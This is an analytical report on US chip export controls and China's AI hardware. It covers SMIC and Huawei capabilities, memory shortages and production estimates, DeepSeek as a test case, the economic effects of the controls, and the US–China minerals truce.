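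Outsiders could underestimate China's chip capabilities because of a hidden supercomputer or an unannounced factory. They could overestimate them if nobody took apart a product like Huawei's laptop, or if a Chinese factory could make a good chip only in small numbers.

Officials can raise a limit that proves too low, but they can't recall chips that have already been exported. If the task they want to prevent is dangerous, that is a reason to set the limit low when the evidence is poor. But a limit that stays too low for years gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and they can spend the extra revenue on developing better chips. The mistake also becomes harder to reverse, because customers who have adapted their software to Chinese chips may not switch back.

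Chinese chipmakers that need foreign tools have reason to keep quiet about their progress, while those that want customers or state subsidies have reason to boast. The Chinese government may also want U.S. officials to think that the controls have failed, so those officials can't assume that China hides its strengths.

### How much to disclose

Publishing a limit lets every company obey it, but also lets a company design a chip just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20. A private letter can quickly restrict such a chip. BIS could get most of the benefits of both by sending letters first and publishing the limit soon afterwards, as it did in 2022. It still had not published the limit in the H20 letter when it issued its January 2026 rule, nine months later. By then it had little reason to keep the limit private, since Nvidia had already told its investors roughly what the letter covered.

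Hiding the details of weapons work is easier to justify, because a foreign laboratory could use them directly. BIS can still show the details to GAO's auditors or to members of Congress with security clearances, who can ask whether the limit makes sense. Some of the reasoning can also be public, as GAO showed when it published the main conclusions of the Energy Department's 1998 study without describing a weapon.

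BIS could also publish the total TPP of the chips it licenses for export to China each quarter, without naming the buyers. Outsiders could then compare what the United States licenses with what China makes for itself and what smugglers bring in. Because so few American companies sell these chips, competitors might work out one another's sales from the figures, but publishing them several months late would make that less useful.

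Publishing evidence about China's chips does less harm when it comes from products that anyone can buy. TechInsights sells its findings, and other engineers can repeat its measurements. Huawei may respond by removing markings from its chips, but it can't hide the size of the transistors. Publishing information from a spy or an intercepted message is riskier because it could expose the source. If BIS relies on such information for a limit, officials outside the agency should at least test it against public teardowns, import figures and benchmarks.

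## How far behind is China in chips?

China's best AI models trail the best American ones by a few months. Its best AI chip is about four years behind Nvidia's, and its most advanced factories are about six years behind TSMC's. China also makes far fewer AI chips than the United States can buy from TSMC, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The table gives a recent estimate of each gap. All rows but the last come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, mostly from its *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Epoch derives two of the rows from its estimates of memory supply, so an error in those estimates would affect both.

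| Gap | Latest estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | SMIC fits half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC | SMIC's yields |
| Single AI chip | Huawei's Ascend 950 has 15% of the TPP of Nvidia's B300 | How much of it software can use |
| HBM | Nvidia gets 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers | Yields at new Chinese plants |
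| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million by Huawei, 5.9 million by Nvidia | Huawei's access to foreign memory |
| Computing power added since 2022 | About 10% in China, 72% in the United States | Smuggled chips |
| AI models | Four to seven months | What the tests cover |

### How SMIC manages without EUV

SMIC prints its finest patterns with immersion DUV machines. The narrowest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

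line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and can't go below 0.25. Immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. If k is 0.28, they can print lines 40 nanometres wide, which repeat every 80 nanometres if the gaps are the same width. The finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip repeat about every 40 nanometres. An EUV machine can print those in one exposure because its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

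A factory without EUV can split the pattern between two masks. It prints every second wire, then shifts the pattern 40 nanometres and prints the wires in between. It can also print a line, coat both sides with a thin film and remove the line, which leaves two narrower lines of film. Repeating the process leaves four. Further exposures cut the lines to length.

Every extra exposure adds steps that can ruin a chip, and poor alignment between exposures can ruin it too. If wires and gaps are 20 nanometres wide and the second pattern lands 5 nanometres off, the gap on one side shrinks to 15, which slows signals and can cause a short circuit. The extra steps also take time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascend processors, while similar processes at TSMC take about three.

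SMIC's yields are uncertain. *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), a briefing from FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, puts Huawei's yields as low as 20% "relative to Taiwan". The briefing gives no source for this figure, which presumably means a fifth of TSMC's yield.

Defects reduce the yield of large AI chips most, because a bigger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area. Epoch assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The formula gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer Ascend 950. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies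 for this reason.

SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. TSMC passed 113 million around 2020, so SMIC is about six years behind on this measure. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20%.

Huawei hopes to get round this limit by stacking two layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phones, and *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that the Mate 90 Pro Max, unveiled on 1 October 2026, has a stacked processor. Stacking lowers the yield further, because both layers have to work. If 70% of small dies work, about half of the pairs do, but for 800-square-millimetre dies the share of working pairs falls to 1–2%. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030.

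### China's own lithography machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the team, which included former ASML engineers, finished it in early 2025 using parts from old ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

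An EUV machine also needs mirrors to steer the light, because glass absorbs it. If each mirror reflects 70% of the light, only about 3% is left after ten of them. The mirrors must be extremely smooth, or the pattern blurs. Jacobs reports that the Changchun institute developing such mirrors was still behind Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, in accuracy and consistency.

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but commercial chips made with its EUV machines did not appear until 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time because they can study a machine that already works, but they would then have to build dozens of reliable ones.

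In October 2026 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). His statement is evidence that the work continues, but he gave no date for a finished machine, so it is unclear how far the work has progressed.

China is closer to replacing ASML's immersion DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that production had begun by July 2026, with limited commercial use to follow. But the leading Chinese machine contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The machine's makers may therefore struggle to produce it in large numbers.

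### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950. They do arithmetic at the same speed, but the 950DT has much faster memory than the 950PR.

| Chip | First available | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
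| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 140,000 | 22 |

The Ascend 950 is slower at arithmetic than the 910C it follows. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggests a reason: TSMC may have made most or all of the 910C's dies, and Huawei may be struggling to get equally good ones from SMIC.

TPP also overstates what Ascends can do in practice. The 910C has 79% of the H100's TPP, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed only 60% as well. Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help.

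The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller. The B300 has nearly seven times the TPP of the 950DT but only twice its bandwidth, and the 950DT reads its memory faster than an H100 does. Like the H20, the 950DT should therefore do relatively well at generating answers for a few users at a time.

Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's Ascend 950. In September 2026, Huawei announced that the Ascend 960, with twice the 950's performance, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). That may narrow the gap to just under nine times. Epoch expects Huawei to first roughly match Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, with the Ascend 970 in late 2028.

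### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's GB200 rack joins 72 Blackwell chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks. SemiAnalysis calculates that each 910C does a third as much arithmetic as a Blackwell chip, but that the whole system does 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 1.7 times as many as Nvidia's rack.

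Nvidia can use copper cables because its 72 chips are close together. Huawei's chips are in racks too far apart for copper to carry such fast signals, so it uses optical modules to convert the signals to light. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* counts 6,912 of these modules in one CloudMatrix, or 18 for each Ascend. Each module uses electricity and can fail.

The CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack about 145. Huawei's system therefore uses nearly four times the power for 1.7 times the arithmetic, or about 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

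A working data centre shows a similar gap in power efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia whose equipment can draw 170 megawatts and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. A server full of H100s draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and the GB200 rack needs about 0.8 kilowatts for the same computing power. Epoch based its Horinger figures partly on satellite images of the cooling equipment, so they are approximate.

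McGuire says China has at least as much electricity as the United States, so this inefficiency may raise Huawei's costs more than it limits what Huawei can build.

Larger systems have a networking problem that more electricity can't solve. Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD can connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can send data at full speed at the same time, but distant chips in the SuperPoD communicate over shared links that can become congested. Programmers therefore have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Some models suit this design, especially those divided into many "experts", only a few of which process each word. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well the system handles other work.

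### The shortage of memory

SMIC's yields are poor, but it has enough factory capacity to make up for them. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000. At the 35% yield calculated above, 20,000 wafers would provide about a million good Ascend 950 dies, enough for half a million processors a month, which is far more than Huawei is making.

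Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its AI chips. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, aims to produce a version of HBM3 by the end of 2026, according to FDD Action. Nvidia's H100 has used HBM3 since 2022.

Chinese companies stockpiled around 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage. Its 950PR chip probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, which leaves the scarce HBM for the 950DT. Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage, according to Inc. Russia.

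Epoch expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Nvidia would go from having 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get domestically to having 11 times as much. But Nvidia is also pairing more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, so if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM, its output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Even at the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much computing power.

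### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of Chinese production differ widely. The Commerce Department's figure dates from June 2025, and McGuire quotes it alongside his own two scenarios. DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese technology publisher, counts chips from every Chinese vendor, but only high-end ones for data centres.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | – | Huawei |
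| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Huawei |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | Huawei |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | – | Huawei |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Huawei |
| DIGITIMES | 900,000 | 2.1 million | All Chinese vendors |

These estimates depend most on how much memory Huawei is assumed to get. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's estimate for 2026, 750,000 use the slower memory, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Assuming that Huawei could make AI chips only with Chinese HBM would therefore give an estimate close to the Commerce Department's. Similarly, an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate, which McGuire also cites, allowed for up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because there was too little HBM.

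Some of these sources also have an interest in the answer. US officials who defend the controls may prefer a low estimate, while Chinese companies that want customers and investors may announce ambitious targets. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and needs large amounts of HBM.

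Analysts disagree much less when they compare computing power. McGuire puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 3% of Nvidia's in his median case and about 4% in his high case. Epoch estimates just under 4%, and at most 6%. DIGITIMES gives Chinese vendors about 13% of the world market, but that figure covers more companies and appears to count slow and fast chips equally.

Within China, domestic chips have a much larger share. The research firm TrendForce projects that they will make up half of the country's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

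### Installed computing power

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought before the controls, bought legally afterwards, obtained from smugglers or rent abroad. China therefore has more computing power than Huawei's chips alone provide.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of the world total. The two estimates are reasonably consistent, because ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, while Epoch counts chips by location.

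This gap amounts to a little over two years if America's total computing power has grown at the same rate as the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter. That quarterly figure has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the American total was a seventh of its present size in the second half of 2024, so China would now have about as much computing power as the United States had then.

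China's largest data centres are further behind. Epoch estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the American data centre it ranks as the world's largest.

### Why AI models lag by only months

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. These figures only approximate China's lag, because many of the best open models are Chinese but some are American, and some Chinese models are closed.

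Chinese AI models can be much closer to the best than Chinese chips are, partly because developers don't depend on domestic chips for training. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mostly to run finished models. Developers can also use Nvidia servers abroad, as Moonshot has in Thailand, but SMIC has no comparable way to rent an EUV machine.

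Training one model also takes only part of a country's computing power. A company can concentrate its best chips on a single training run and leave less computing power for its customers.

Catching up also takes fewer resources than developing the most advanced models first, because Chinese developers can read published research and avoid methods that failed elsewhere. They can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. FDD Action says reporting suggests that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have done this with American models.

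How many years behind a given gap puts a developer or chipmaker also depends on the speed of progress. McGuire says that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year. If better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a year of progress is equivalent to a 12.6-fold increase in computing power. A developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power, but equally good methods, would then be log 4 ÷ log 12.6 = 0.55 years behind, or about six and a half months. In chip manufacturing, where progress is much slower, SMIC's twofold disadvantage in transistor density amounts to about six years.

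The model figures may understate the lag. American companies test their best models for months before releasing them, so a comparison of released models leaves out their newest work. Developers can also tune a model for well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the leaders than it is in ordinary use.

Test scores also don't show how many people a developer can serve. Running a model for millions of users takes far more chips than testing it, and the hardware shortage is likely to be most visible there. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. That is half as many as Epoch expects Huawei to make for all its customers in 2026.

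## Have the controls slowed China?

The controls have very probably reduced the number of advanced chips that China can make. Their effect on Chinese AI models is harder to see, since the best Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. American suppliers have also lost some sales because of the controls, and Chinese toolmakers have gained customers. China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs.

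### The missing comparison

Researchers can only estimate how much the controls have slowed China, because they can't observe what Chinese companies would have done if they had been free to buy EUV machines and H100s.

The controls may have caused SMIC to fall further behind TSMC, but the lag alone doesn't prove it. SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC had a comparable process, and it is now about six years behind. Companies that could buy any machine they wanted have fallen behind TSMC too. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and Intel took years longer than planned to get its 10-nanometre process working.

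The controls may not have caused the 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022, though CSIS points out that it came after them. The country-wide rules appeared only that October, and Chinese factories also faced lockdowns and weak demand for phones and computers that year.

A Chinese advance doesn't prove that the controls failed, because China might have advanced further without them. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes how Beijing presented Huawei's new phones as a sign that China was out-innovating the controls, while Gina Raimondo said the controls were working because the phones' chip was years behind. Comparing Huawei's phones over time is a better test. Its top phone of 2020 had a 5-nanometre processor from TSMC, and the Mate 60 Pro of 2023 had a 7-nanometre one from SMIC. Huawei would almost certainly have stayed with TSMC if it could, so the controls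 set its phones back by at least a generation.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers what would have happened if SMIC had received its first EUV machine in 2019, as it would have without American pressure on the Dutch. It predicts that SMIC would have bought many more with state money and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC, and that Chinese memory makers would have had better tools for making HBM. The article makes a convincing case that China would now be making many more AI chips. Its prediction that SMIC would rank second is more speculative, since Samsung and Intel have had EUV machines for years without coming close to TSMC.

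### What the controls cost American suppliers

To estimate a rule's effect, economists often compare companies it affected with similar ones it didn't. This method suits the Entity List, which names only some companies. If a listed company's sales fall from 100 to 60 while sales at similar unlisted companies rise from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is a fall of 50 rather than 40, because the listed company would presumably have grown too. The method doesn't suit the October 2022 rules, which covered every advanced chip factory in China and left none for comparison.

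*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the best-known study of American suppliers. It matches US restrictions on 732 Chinese organisations with records of who sold to whom. When BIS listed a Chinese customer, its American suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion.

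Suppliers also dropped some Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared these customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries, and their revenue, profits and employment fell compared with similar companies.

The $130 billion reflects what investors expected suppliers to lose over many years, so it is not an annual cost. The study's data end around when the country-wide chip rules began.

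Lost sales could weaken American technology if companies respond by spending less on research. ITIF, a Washington research institute, makes this argument with an economic model in *Decoupling Risks* (2025), but the model assumes that American chip companies lose the entire Chinese market. There is little sign of such damage so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at thirty companies and found no harm to innovation, according to a summary in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending either. Nvidia's market value rose from about $300 billion in October 2022 to more than $4 trillion in 2025, so it has not lacked money for research.

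Toolmakers did better than some analysts expected. Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (October 2022) forecast that four American toolmakers would lose between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion a year, out of $16.2 billion in Chinese sales. Chinese demand for equipment to make older chips kept many toolmakers' sales growing. But companies told CSIS that their sales would have grown considerably faster if Chinese factories had not been replacing American tools.

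Foreign competitors took some of the business. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, used monthly trade figures to study products that the United States had restricted on its own. American chip exports to China fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. Some of the increase from Singapore may have come from American companies with factories there.

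### What happened to listed Chinese companies

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) applies the same method to Chinese companies on the Entity List. It estimates that being listed cut their revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. Listing had no clear effect on profits or on the companies' ability to pay their debts, so they generally survived.

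These large effects may overstate the harm to Chinese industry. The researchers had enough financial data for only 149 of 1,227 listed companies, and those came from many industries. They also couldn't see whether a listed company had moved its business to a new, unlisted one. If it had, its recorded revenue would fall even though the work continued.

Restrictions can also lead companies to do more research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, studied a 2007 American rule on dual-use exports to China. It compared companies whose imports fell just inside the rule with those whose imports fell just outside it. The affected companies raised research spending by 49% and patenting by 41%. Albertson and colleagues cite several recent papers that found similar increases after Entity List designations.

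A company can do more research without being better off. A Chinese toolmaker that spends five years reproducing a machine it could have bought may earn many patents and still end up behind. Patent counts since 2018 also combine the effects of the controls and the trade war. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* that American tariffs reduced patent filings by the Chinese companies most exposed to them.

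Knowledge from American companies may be reaching China more slowly. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that American patent applications in China fell 12% to 40% in restricted fields relative to other fields. But Chinese engineers can still read about the same inventions in American patents, so the fall may mostly mean that American companies expect to sell less in China.

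### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted that chip. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the 2.8 million chip hours of final training took about 57 days. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip hour, which gives the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million. That figure leaves out staff and earlier experiments.

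The H800's slow links influenced how DeepSeek built V3. The model has 671 billion parameters but, because it is divided into experts, uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced the traffic between servers. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, for managing communication instead of doing the model's main arithmetic.

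In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Critics of the controls thought R1 showed that Chinese engineers had learned from a shortage of chips to manage with fewer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Brookings Institution article that said the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress in this way.

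Supporters answered that Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so V3 tested only the first and weakest version of the rules. Efficient methods also help developers with more chips. If a technique halves the computing power a model needs, a company with ten times as many chips can use it too and keeps its tenfold advantage.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave supporters of the controls more evidence in a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers, saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After R1 came out, DeepSeek had to limit access to its paid service, presumably because it had too few chips to serve everyone. Wang Qi, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, warned that chip shortages could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive.

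The controls cause only part of the shortage. AI Frontiers cites press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies ran badly. DeepSeek can still be short of chips if the idle ones are too scattered or unreliable for its work.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in versions with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, and adapted it to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba then hurried to order the Ascend 950. It says the 950PR version significantly outperforms the H20, which is true of its arithmetic, but the 950PR reads its memory at less than half the H20's speed. DeepSeek said the price of its larger model could fall considerably once Huawei's new systems "ship at scale",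 which suggests that a lack of chips was keeping the price up.

Training a model on Ascends is harder than running a finished one, and DeepSeek had reportedly failed to train its R2 model on them. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team claimed a partial success with V4, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from most of its data. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported the same week that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

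DeepSeek has since committed itself further to Huawei. On 30 September it released versions of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) explain that Huawei lacks a leading AI developer to prove its chips, while DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

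DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that it reportedly plans to install would have about 40 times the total TPP of the V3 cluster, though some will have to serve users. If V5 comes close to the best American models, the United States will have lost much of its influence over how Chinese developers train their models. If DeepSeek has to return to Nvidia again, it will be because Huawei's software or supply is still the obstacle.

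### Do the controls buy useful time?

Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI developer Anthropic, defended the controls soon after R1 appeared. He expected AI to surpass nearly all humans at nearly all tasks within a few years, and thought that a country with millions of chips at that point could gain a lasting advantage. On this view, the controls don't have to hold China back for ever, only until then. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.)

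The controls seem to have gained the United States little time so far. Chinese models are roughly four to seven months behind American ones. If Chinese developers would have caught up without the controls, the controls account for that whole gap in released models. Their effect is larger if China would otherwise have taken the lead, and smaller if American developers would have stayed ahead anyway.

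Even a few months could matter if AI is improving quickly, but only if the United States uses them well, such as by strengthening its defences against AI-assisted hacking. If the most important advances in AI come after 2030, when China may have its own EUV machines, the controls will have had their greatest effect too early.

AI Frontiers also argues that having the best model may matter less than Amodei assumes if countries gain most from using AI in ordinary businesses. But businesses also need chips to run models, and the controls seem to have had more effect there. By mid-2025 Huawei had almost no AI data centre business abroad. The only deal AI Frontiers could find, for 3,000 Ascend chips in Malaysia, fell through when the Malaysian government withdrew its announcement.

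### Do they speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS argue that any American advantage from the controls may be temporary. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since its big push began in 2014 and 2015. It aimed to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025 but reached only about 30%, partly because Chinese companies preferred better foreign products. The controls changed that preference by making foreign supplies unreliable.

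The figures for chipmaking tools support this argument. Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Their share in etching and thin-film deposition had reached 40%. If the market stayed near $50 billion, the rise from 2024 to 2025 moved about $5 billion of annual sales to Chinese companies. Toolmakers also learn from their customers, because daily use in a factory exposes a machine's faults.

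Subsidies and experience would have eventually raised Chinese toolmakers' market share, but the timing suggests that the controls helped. The toolmakers gained little share when they had subsidies but no captive customers.

Supporters of the controls can reply that most of these gains were probably in equipment for older chips. China still has no EUV machine in production and makes too little HBM. A Chinese etching company can gain customers because of the controls while SMIC loses more because it can't buy the best lithography machines. The controls can therefore speed up self-reliance and slow advanced chipmaking at the same time, at least for several years.

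Lifting the controls might not reverse the trend either. In 2024 China reportedly told its telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. It has also discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200, which the United States was willing to license. American companies would probably regain only part of the market they lost.

### Would weaker chips keep China dependent?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has argued for selling China chips that are good but not the best. In July 2025 he said Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology. Such sales take business from Huawei, and programmers who keep using Nvidia's CUDA software have less reason to learn Huawei's. President Trump seems to agree. In November 2026 he suggested Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according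 to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

This was more plausible when Chinese companies could buy chips freely and expected that to continue. When they lost access to the H20 in April 2025, they learned the danger of depending on Washington. DeepSeek's new tools also make it easier to switch away from Nvidia. They include Ascend support for TileLang, a language for writing the small programs that do a model's arithmetic. A developer who writes in TileLang has less code to replace when switching chips than one who writes directly for CUDA.

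The sales also give China computing power immediately, while any dependence on American chips takes years to develop and Beijing can act to prevent it. A buyer can train models on H200s now and still plan to switch to Ascends. Selling weaker chips would work best if China couldn't make enough of its own, so supporters of such sales have good reason to want the controls on chipmaking tools kept.

### Minerals and the trade truce

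China has answered American controls with its own. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium, which is used in radar and power chips, and germanium, which is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted HBM, China banned exports of both metals to American buyers, along with antimony and superhard materials. China produced about 99% of the world's raw gallium in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

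In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements. Several are used in strong magnets for motors and weapons.

The two governments escalated again that autumn. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company if one listed owner has 30% and another has 20%. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership, so if a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, it covers all three. But it would not cover a company in which listed owners held 49%, even if they controlled the board.

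Ten days later China announced much wider rare earth controls. O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) reports that foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to re-export goods from third countries if the goods contained certain Chinese materials. China was claiming authority over foreign-made goods, much as Washington does under the foreign direct product rule.

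Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the affiliates rule, and in exchange China paused its new rare earth controls, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Both pauses were due to end in November 2026, but that September the two governments extended the truce by two months. Each published its part of the extension on 9 November.

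| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare earth controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for US buyers | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| US remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 |

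Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS has not changed the affiliates rule, which will return automatically if BIS does nothing.

The truce has not restored normal trade in minerals. Exporters still need Chinese licences, and rare earth shipments remain far below their level before the 2025 trade war, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

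China's controls may weaken its own position over time, just as American ones encourage Chinese toolmakers. Albertson and colleagues cite a study of China's 2010 restrictions on rare earth exports, which found that industries outside China that use rare earths then innovated and exported more. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

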